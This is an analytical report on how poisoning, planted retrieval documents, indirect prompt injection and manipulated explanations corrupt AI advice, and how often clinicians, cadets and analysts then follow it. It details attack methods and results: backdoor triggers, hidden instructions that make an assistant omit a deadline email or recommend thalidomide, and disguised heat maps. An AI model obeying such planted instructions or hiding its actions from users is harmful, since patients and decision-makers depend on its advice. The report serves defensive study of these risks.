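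The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

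Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results make triggers look easy to plant, but they may not carry over to decision support, for two reasons. First, Souly and colleagues tested two behaviours during initial training, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and a user would notice either immediately. Second, a false medical claim may need more documents than a trigger. The trigger phrase hardly occurs elsewhere in the training data, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently, whereas a false claim about a common drug has to compete with many accurate pages about that drug.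 Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

Poisoning can also have subtler effects. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues, who used as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to give chosen words or phrases negative associations. If the phrase were a company's name, an analyst might read a slightly hostile assessment of that company without noticing anything odd.

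It is also unclear how long a trigger lasts. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching trigger slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether triggers survive the full fine-tuning and safety training of a commercial model, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### Planted documents in a searched collection

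An attacker may be able to plant a document in the searched collection just by publishing a web page or submitting a report that the system will index. The attacker does not have to wait for the next round of training.

The search software usually converts the question *q* and each passage *t* into lists of numbers, *E*(*q*) and *E*(*t*), chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then scores each passage by

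*s*(*q*, *t*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*t*),

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The model receives only the *k* passages with the highest scores, often five or ten. A planted passage therefore has to score well for the chosen question and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The size of the collection gives little protection because passages about other subjects score too low to compete.

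*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that planting five texts per question in collections of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. In both cases, the attacker chose the question in advance. Routine questions, such as the recommended dose of a drug, are easier to anticipate than what an analyst will ask on a particular day.

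A model might still reject a planted document if it could tell the document from a genuine one. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, using 500 invented hospital cases, all reviewed by a physician. For each case, they gave 21 models an authentic clinical guideline and a copy with a single harmful or misleading change, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

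The models tended to choose whichever version came first. They chose it 82.3% of the time when it was authentic and 63.3% of the time when it was altered, so the content shifted their choice by only 19 percentage points. An attacker who can get a planted document to the top of the search results therefore gains a large advantage from its position alone.

The models were best at spotting a guideline marked as out of date, choosing it in only 11.9% of cases. They did worst when a drug warning had been removed, choosing the altered version in 61.7% of cases. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's written reasons described the two versions as equivalent. The percentages for each type of change are doubtful because the preprint's counts by type add up to 12,002, more than the total number of decisions. The difference between the best and worst types is probably too large for this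 discrepancy to explain.

The false material can also be in the question, for example because someone has tampered with the patient's record. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on clinical questions that each contained an invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that there were 300 questions and mentions a fictitious blood test called "serum neurostatin". The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. A clinician who misremembered the name of a test could get the same response without any attack.

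### Instructions hidden in documents, images and messages

Prompt injection works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they process. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the instruction is in the user's own message. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in an email, web page or file that the system will process for someone else, who may not be able to see it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, file metadata and images among the places to hide an instruction, so a model that reads both scans and text could receive one from a scan.

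Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to make an unsafe or unsuitable recommendation, such as an opioid for a headache. A program added hidden instructions, sometimes backed by fabricated studies, to the message in which the patient asked for treatment. At the next turn, the models made the attacker's recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the attack. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still made the recommendation in 75 conversations.

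In the opioid scenarios, the models gave the unsafe recommendation at the final turn in 18 of 36 attacked conversations. They also gave mildly inappropriate recommendations in 10 of the 36 conversations without an attack. Without that comparison, readers would blame the attack for errors the models were already making.

Lee and colleagues then tested larger models on one scenario, in which the attacker tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Fifteen runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. The attacker also had an unusually strong position, because malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote her message before the model received it. Models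 are supposed to follow the user's message, so these tests do not show how well they resist instructions in a document.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of indirect injection, a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of this. In the other nine, they checked only one of these conditions. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks ordinary.

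Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those of Lee and colleagues, but they are per attempt, and an attacker can send many emails. At 0.5%, 200 attempts would produce one success on average. But participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom know this much, and Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

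### A summary of twenty reports, two of them planted

Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether a foreign brigade has left its base near the border, and the system retrieves twenty reports. Of the eighteen genuine ones, two describe vehicles still at the base, one mentions empty railway wagons at a nearby station, and the rest concern other matters. An opponent has planted the remaining two reports, a post on a local news site and a message from a supposed resident. Both give 12 March as the date of departure, in different words.

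The model has to reduce perhaps forty pages to one paragraph. Because the planted reports answer the question directly, they are likely to appear near the top of the search results and take up much of the summary. The model may also shorten "An unsigned post on a local site claims that the brigade left on 12 March" to "the brigade reportedly left on 12 March", omitting that the source is an unsigned post, which is the analyst's best reason to doubt the claim.

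Next, the model combines the two planted reports because they agree, and writes "several reports indicate that the brigade left on 12 March". It may add that railway wagons were at the station, which is true and seems to fit. It reduces the two vehicle sightings to "some equipment may remain". Each sentence has some basis in the twenty reports, but the paragraph as a whole is badly wrong. A hidden instruction in one of the planted reports could also make the model leave out the sightings altogether, much as the assistant in the competition left out the deadline.

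Reports that appear to agree can raise the analyst's estimate far more than they should. Suppose the genuine evidence puts the chance that the brigade has left at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a report of a departure is normally four times as likely if the brigade has left as if it has not. One such report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a chance of 31%. Two independent reports raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%. If both repeat a single source, the second adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 31%. If an opponent would have planted both whether or not the brigade had moved, neither adds anything, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

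The error can then spread. The analyst writes that the brigade has probably left and files this report in the same database. A colleague who asks the same question a week later gets three reports of a departure, one from a trusted author. Treating the reports as independent raises the estimated chance that the brigade has left to 88%. Even if the two planted reports are then removed, the claim remains in the analyst's report.

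Even without an attacker, a summary can make a false claim look independently confirmed if two newspapers copied the same mistaken agency story. Analysts had to watch for such circular reporting long before language models. An attacker, however, can choose the claim and supply a second, seemingly independent source, and corrupting an opponent's data this way has obvious military uses. The analyst's best protection is a link from each sentence to the report it came from, provided they follow the link and ask who wrote the report.

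### Defences against attackers who adapt

Several simple defences block most fixed attacks but fail against attacks that adapt to them. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the prompt and tells the model to concentrate on them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved documents so that the model still follows it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that revised the attack after each failure succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

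Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Some of the 12 were designed to stop users from extracting forbidden content, which is a different problem from corrupted advice. The researchers also gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take to break it. An attacker with little money or few chances to try may succeed much less often.

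This makes the results for other defences hard to rely on. In the study of invented clinical details by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, a warning in the prompt lowered the average rate at which models elaborated on those details from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. But the invented details were the same with and without the warning, and an attacker who knew about it could choose more believable ones. Alber and colleagues checked the model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about four in five of its alarms were correct. An attacker who knew what the graph contained could look for false claims that it did not cover. *PoisonedRAG* tested several defences against planted documents and found them insufficient even when the attacks were not adapted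 to them.

The most encouraging figure may be the 0.5% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, because the competitors could read the model's replies and revise their attacks, though some attacks still succeeded.

### Whether users notice

The language-model experiments described so far scored only the model's output. In the competition, for instance, a program and a second language model checked whether an attack had succeeded and remained hidden, and no user read the misleading summary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had people work with compromised assistants. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each of them three of nine tasks. In one task, participants used an assistant to choose the best job candidate, but a hidden note in a CV had influenced its ranking. In another, they prepared a medical report with an assistant that had received a tampered questionnaire.

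Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. With a single disclaimer at the start, participants noticed the attack 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The alert requires a system that can recognise suspicious output from the assistant, and a real attacker would try to avoid triggering it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

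Li and colleagues conclude that experts are more vulnerable than other users. With the disclaimer, people with advanced technical experience noticed 6.8% of attacks and the others noticed 9.6%. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The expertise was also in computing, so the results don't show whether doctors would catch a skewed diagnosis. They do suggest that technical experience gives little protection.

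The study mainly measured whether people noticed the attack and could explain what had happened, so it cannot show how many of them made a worse decision because of it. Someone who saw nothing odd in the assistant's ranking may still have read the CVs and picked the right candidate, while others may have felt uneasy about the ranking but accepted it anyway.

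## How wrong advice becomes a wrong decision

To measure the damage from an attack, one has to count wrong decisions. Four quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- *h* is the person's unaided accuracy.
- *a* is the accuracy of the AI's advice.
- *r* is the chance that a person who is wrong switches to right advice.
- *w* is the chance that a person who is right switches to wrong advice.

### Joint accuracy and the break-even point

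Take a radiologist who forms an opinion on a scan, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps the opinion or switches. There are only two answers, cancer or no cancer, so if the radiologist and the AI are both wrong, they agree and nothing changes. Assume also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on scans the radiologist misreads than on any others. That leaves four cases:

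| Radiologist's first answer | AI's advice | How often this happens | Chance that the final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *ah* | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | *a*(1 − *h*) | *r* |
| Right | Wrong | (1 − *a*)*h* | 1 − *w* |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the joint accuracy:

*J* = *ah* + *a*(1 − *h*)*r* + (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *w*)

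In an invented example, the radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly without the AI, accepts the AI's correct advice 70% of the time after misreading a scan, and abandons a correct reading 30% of the time when the AI contradicts it. If the AI is right 95% of the time, *J* is 0.760 + 0.133 + 0.028, or about 0.92. If an attack cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, *J* falls to 0.480 + 0.084 + 0.224, or about 0.79. The attack lowers the AI's accuracy by 35 percentage points and the joint decision's by only 13, but the radiologist would now do slightly better without the AI.

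To find the point at which this happens, subtract *h* from *J*:

*J* − *h* = *a*(1 − *h*)*r* − (1 − *a*)*hw*

The first term is the share of decisions that the advice rescues, and the second is the share it ruins. They are equal when

*a* = *hw* / (*hw* + (1 − *h*)*r*),

which for this radiologist is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If *r* and *w* were equal, the break-even point would be *h* itself, 0.80. In other words, someone who gives way to bad advice as readily as to good advice gains only from an AI more accurate than they are. This radiologist can profit from a much worse one because they resist most of its mistakes.

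The break-even point is an average over all cases, and an attacker may not care about the average. On the scans the attacker corrupts, *a* is zero and accuracy is *h*(1 − *w*), or 0.56, compared with 0.94 if the advice had been right. The attacker would have to corrupt about a third of all scans to bring the whole caseload down to the break-even point. Corrupting one scan in a thousand lowers *J* by less than 0.04 percentage points, which no hospital would find in its statistics, but the decision for that patient still has only a 56% chance of being right.

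The derivation assumes that the radiologist commits to an answer before seeing the advice. Many systems show the advice first, so nobody can observe a switch. In those systems, *r* and *w* still make sense as departures from what the person would have decided alone, but estimating them requires a comparison group.

### Why hard cases make better targets

Independence is a convenient assumption, and an attacker can choose to violate it. Consider a scan on which the AI would have given right advice. Corrupting that advice reduces the chance of a correct decision by

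*L* = (1 − *h*)*r* + *hw* = *w* + (1 − *h*)(*r* − *w*).

The loss *L* has two parts: the help that the radiologist no longer gets, and the right answers that the radiologist abandons because of the wrong advice. If *r* is larger than *w*, *L* grows as *h* falls, so the attacker does more damage on scans that radiologists find hard.

Say that half the scans are easy, with an unaided accuracy of 0.95, and half are hard, at 0.65, which keeps the average at 0.80. With *r* and *w* as before, the loss is 0.32 on an easy scan and 0.44 on a hard one. Corrupting 20 scans costs 6.4 correct decisions if they are all easy, 7.6 if the attacker picks them at random and 8.8 if they are all hard. (For someone who gave way more readily to wrong advice than to right advice, the order would reverse, because easy scans offer more right answers to ruin.)

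This calculation holds *w* constant, which favours the defender. A radiologist who is unsure of a faint shadow is probably easier to talk out of a correct reading than one looking at a plain fracture. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm the harder its output is to check. If *w* rises to 0.50 on the hard scans, the loss on each is 0.57 and accuracy on the corrupted ones falls to about a third. The attacker can target hard cases without knowing the individual radiologist, because it is fairly predictable that small tumours and distant vehicles will be difficult.

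### The public survey behind the West Point study

Experiments can measure *r* and *w*, but few use a military task, and some of those that do come from one group of researchers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and no chance to revise.

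Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts people about half the time, however accurate they are. Participants therefore switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of all disagreements, unless many of them also changed answers that the adviser agreed with.

People switched 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Disagreements were no more frequent there, so people must have been more willing to switch when they disagreed. This fits the argument about hard targets, although the figure includes switches to correct advice. People who had done badly in practice also switched more often. Those with no correct practice answers switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

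Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and found that the estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpreted the peak in the middle as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overestimate their knowledge.

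The curve shows who listens to an AI, but not who is misled by it, because half the advice was right and switching was not in itself an error. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little data at the top of the index. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an adviser.

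### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only for the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide.

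Cadets switched to wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% CI 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (95% CI 15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex.

Even the adjusted rates are lower than *w*, because a participant whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the same wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as in practice, *w* was about 0.11 for cadets and 0.35 for the public. The real values are probably somewhat higher, since the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing was hidden.

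Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. They call this algorithm aversion. But they counted advice as followed only when the participant switched answers. About half the advice was right, so by this count people rejected roughly nine out of ten pieces of right advice. Many of these "rejections" must be rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right and there was no reason to switch. The figures are therefore weak evidence about *r*, and the conclusion that aversion is the more common problem seems poorly supported.

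Participants were about as likely to switch on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so these comparisons are more dependable than the levels.) Apparent automation bias may therefore be a readiness to take advice from anyone. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but an attacker can exploit that trust by corrupting the system after it has passed its tests.

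Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets harder to mislead. This is plausible, but their regression gives little support to the AI part of the explanation, because participants with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for group. The cadets also answered three years later than the public group, all attended one American academy, and were more often men (72% compared with 43%). The experiment therefore does not show why these cadets followed wrong advice less often.

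The study also doesn't test whether operators notice a vehicle that the system has missed, which is an important error under attack. Every participant had an aircraft to identify and received advice about it. When an attack hides a vehicle, the operator receives no advice and has to notice that something is missing.

### When people can see for themselves

An Australian experiment found no sign that trainee officers followed wrong advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers watch short films through the sight of a simulated remote weapon and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films had correct or incorrect labels imitating the output of object-recognition software. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference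 to how often the officers decided correctly.

The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned everyone that the labels might be wrong, and they think this may have led people to disregard the labels. But participants could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, and in Clip Series 1, the first of the two sets of films, that object strongly affected their decisions. A commander who receives a name on a list has no such picture, so the result is poor evidence about targeting tools that produce such lists.

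### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical trials come closer to professional work, and a few have deliberately inserted errors into language models' advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and critically evaluating their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave one group error-free recommendations and inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

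Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases that nobody had tampered with. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right on about 62% of the other three, a loss of 29 points.

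That loss corresponds to *L*, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. It is smaller than the invented radiologist's 38 points, but it is an average over all participants. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. The others could hardly be misled by it, so the effect on those who consulted it was presumably larger. The sample was small and the cases were fictitious, but participants were randomly assigned, so the flawed advice is the likely cause of the difference, and the training evidently did not prevent it.

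*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received errors in three of six cases, so the trial measures how well a warning works but not how much harm the errors did.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measures *r* and *w* most directly. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The errors in those answers were the model's own rather than planted by the researchers. Before deciding whether to revise an answer, the physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer.

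Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched in 110 of 171 cases, so *r* was 0.64. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, so *w* was 0.35. The estimate of *w* is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.49. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

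Their counts make it possible to check the formula. The model was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, and putting the measured rates into the formula gives a joint accuracy of 0.841, close to the observed 0.826. Part of the gap arises because the model's errors were not independent of the physicians'. The model was wrong in 20% of the cases that physicians first got wrong but only 9% of those they first got right, so it was less reliable when they needed help. The rest of the gap comes from six decisions in which a physician dropped a right answer that the model agreed with, which the formula doesn't allow for.

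The averages combine two very different rates. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one passage supported a wrong answer, but in 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The next table uses these rates in the formulas, with *h* at 0.71 throughout for simplicity.

| Decisions | *r* | *w* | Break-even AI accuracy | Accuracy on attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
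| All | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| At least one passage seemed to support the model | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| No passage seemed to support it | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

An attacker who could make every wrong answer look supported would leave these physicians right about a quarter of the time on the chosen questions. But the middle row is based on only 23 decisions about wrong advice, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to find a passage convincing. If so, the citations caused less of the switching than the table implies.

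Older experiments with images produced even higher values of *w*. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers were right on 19.8% of the scans with a wrong suggestion. If they would have been right on 80% of those scans without the suggestion, *w* was about 0.75. If they would have been right on only half of them, it was still about 0.60. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers did little better, at 24.8%.

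Other trials report very little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with a model's help, and only 12 (0.2%) met the definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the model was wrong in just 120 readings, so its errors caused harm 10% of the time. This second rate is more relevant to both attacker and defender when the attacker can decide when the model is wrong. It is still low. The pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong anyway, so *w* was somewhat above 0.10.

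Several other studies found similar effects but are described in less detail. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* mentions a simulated diagnosis task in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as probable, but this must refer to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. An attack would therefore harm specialists less, at least in terms of lost help.

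### Whether the person improves on the AI

If people sometimes reject correct advice, a person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, and this is a common finding. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues with the same pattern. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the later two, language models helped physicians, but physicians using a model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

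The formula shows when to expect this. The joint decision beats the AI alone only if the person catches more errors than they reject pieces of right advice:

(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *w*) > *a*(1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)

For the hypothetical radiologist, this holds when the AI's accuracy is below about 0.90. When the AI's accuracy is 0.95, the radiologist lowers it to 0.92. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also scored below their model, at 82.6% compared with 87.5%.

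These trials measured the AI in ordinary use, so they don't show that the hospital should let it decide alone. In ordinary use, the radiologist's reluctance to defer to the AI makes their joint accuracy three points lower than the AI's own. When an attack reduces the AI's accuracy to 0.60, the same reluctance brings joint accuracy to 0.79, nineteen points higher than the AI's. On the corrupted scans alone, the AI is always wrong and the radiologist is right more than half the time. Whether this protection is worth losing three points in ordinary use depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm the errors do, and a trial without an adversary can't establish either.

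### Ordinary errors and chosen ones

No one in these experiments faced an adversary. Either researchers inserted the errors or the model made them unprompted. *w* should be the same for the same wrong advice on the same case, whether it comes from an accident or an attack. But an attacker will usually produce different wrong advice, on different cases, than an accident would, and this can raise or lower *w*.

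Crude attacks may be easier to resist than ordinary errors. In the dermatology study, the model erred disproportionately on questions that physicians also found difficult, where they had least reason to object. An attacker who perturbs an arbitrary scan, by contrast, can make a classifier miss a tumour that any radiologist would see. Advice that contradicts plain evidence is easy to dismiss, and the Australian trainee officers seem to have dismissed it. The values of *w* from clinical trials could therefore overstate the harm from an attacker who corrupts cases indiscriminately.

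A careful attacker can avoid such glaring errors by choosing doubtful cases and a believable wrong answer for each. The errors in the Pakistani trial were clinically significant, but nothing in the published summary suggests that anyone chose them for how well they would deceive. Chanda and colleagues' model misled physicians with passages from real reference works that only happened to look relevant. An attacker who could plant a document in the collection could write the wrong answer into it outright, and might well achieve a *w* closer to 0.65 than to 0.35.

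The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than a careful attacker would risk. About half the advice was wrong in the two aircraft experiments, and the physicians given flawed recommendations got wrong advice on half their cases. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People also change how much they rely on a system as they see it fail repeatedly, but a system stays almost as accurate as before if an attacker corrupts only one case in a thousand. The person then sees the wrong answer after learning to trust the system from 999 sound ones, so *w* is probably higher than in any experiment where half the answers were wrong.

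## Manipulated explanations

In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians abandoned correct answers far more often when a passage seemed to support the model's wrong answer. An attacker who controls the explanation could therefore lead more people to accept wrong advice without changing the advice. Fan, Zhang and Yuan call this an adversarial explanation attack in *When AI Persuades*.

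### How an attacker can change only the explanation

Most systems produce the answer and the explanation in separate steps. For a classifier, a second program usually works out the explanation afterwards. LIME and SHAP, two common programs of this kind, score each feature of a case, such as a defendant's age or number of earlier offences, by how much it raised or lowered the prediction. For images, the equivalent is a heat map.

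The reasons a language model gives need not match the computation behind its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model justify answers that another model had given. Participants said 83% of these justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces, the text the answering model had generated before answering.

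Researchers first attacked the explanations of conventional models. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists an early example by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who crafted misleading explanations of a bail model in 2020. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) planted triggers in image classifiers, much like those in poisoned language models. A trigger in an image can change the prediction, the heat map that explains it, or both. In a "red herring" attack, both change, and the false heat map draws attention away from the changed prediction. In a "full disguise" attack, the prediction changes but the heat map stays the same, so a user who checks it finds nothing odd. A crude false heat map, such as a plain square, would alert an analyst, but a random pattern may only suggest that the explanation program works badly.

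An attacker can influence a language model's explanations through prompt injection, by poisoning its training data, or by taking over software between the model and the screen. *When AI Persuades* gives the example of a financial assistant on a web page, where an intruder rewrites the reasons but cannot change the model's output. The recommendation on the screen still matches the model's records, so comparing the two reveals no discrepancy.

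This attack leaves the AI's answer unchanged, so it leads to a wrong decision mainly when that answer is already wrong. The attacker has to wait for an ordinary error or cause one by another method.

### An experiment on trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan recruited 205 adults from a US university and an online labour market. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had plausible ones. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said whether their trust came mainly from the explanation, their own knowledge or their view of AI.

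The researchers varied the explanations along four dimensions:

- **Reasoning:** a step-by-step argument, an analogy, a "what if" comparison, a list of the deciding factors, a statement of uncertainty, a change of perspective, or a plain statement.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations or proofs, or neither.
- **Tone:** flattering, empathetic or neutral.
- **Presentation:** plain text, or visual emphasis such as tables and bold type.

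They measured the effect by the trust miscalibration gap:

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = E*ᵤ*[*T*(*u*, *q*, *e*_A(*q*, *s*))] − E*ᵤ*[*T*(*u*, *q*, *e*_B(*q*))]

*T* is the trust rating that user *u* gives on question *q* after reading an explanation, and E*ᵤ* is the average over users. The adversarial explanation *e*_A uses the framing *s*, one combination of the four dimensions, and *e*_B is the benign explanation. In the experiment, *e*_A always argued for a wrong answer and *e*_B for a right one, so a gap of zero means that people trusted wrong and right answers equally, and a positive gap means they trusted wrong answers more.

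The headline result is that trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The results by difficulty and field vary much more. (The right-answer averages for medium and hard questions follow from the paper's regression.)

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
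| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 | −1.10 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

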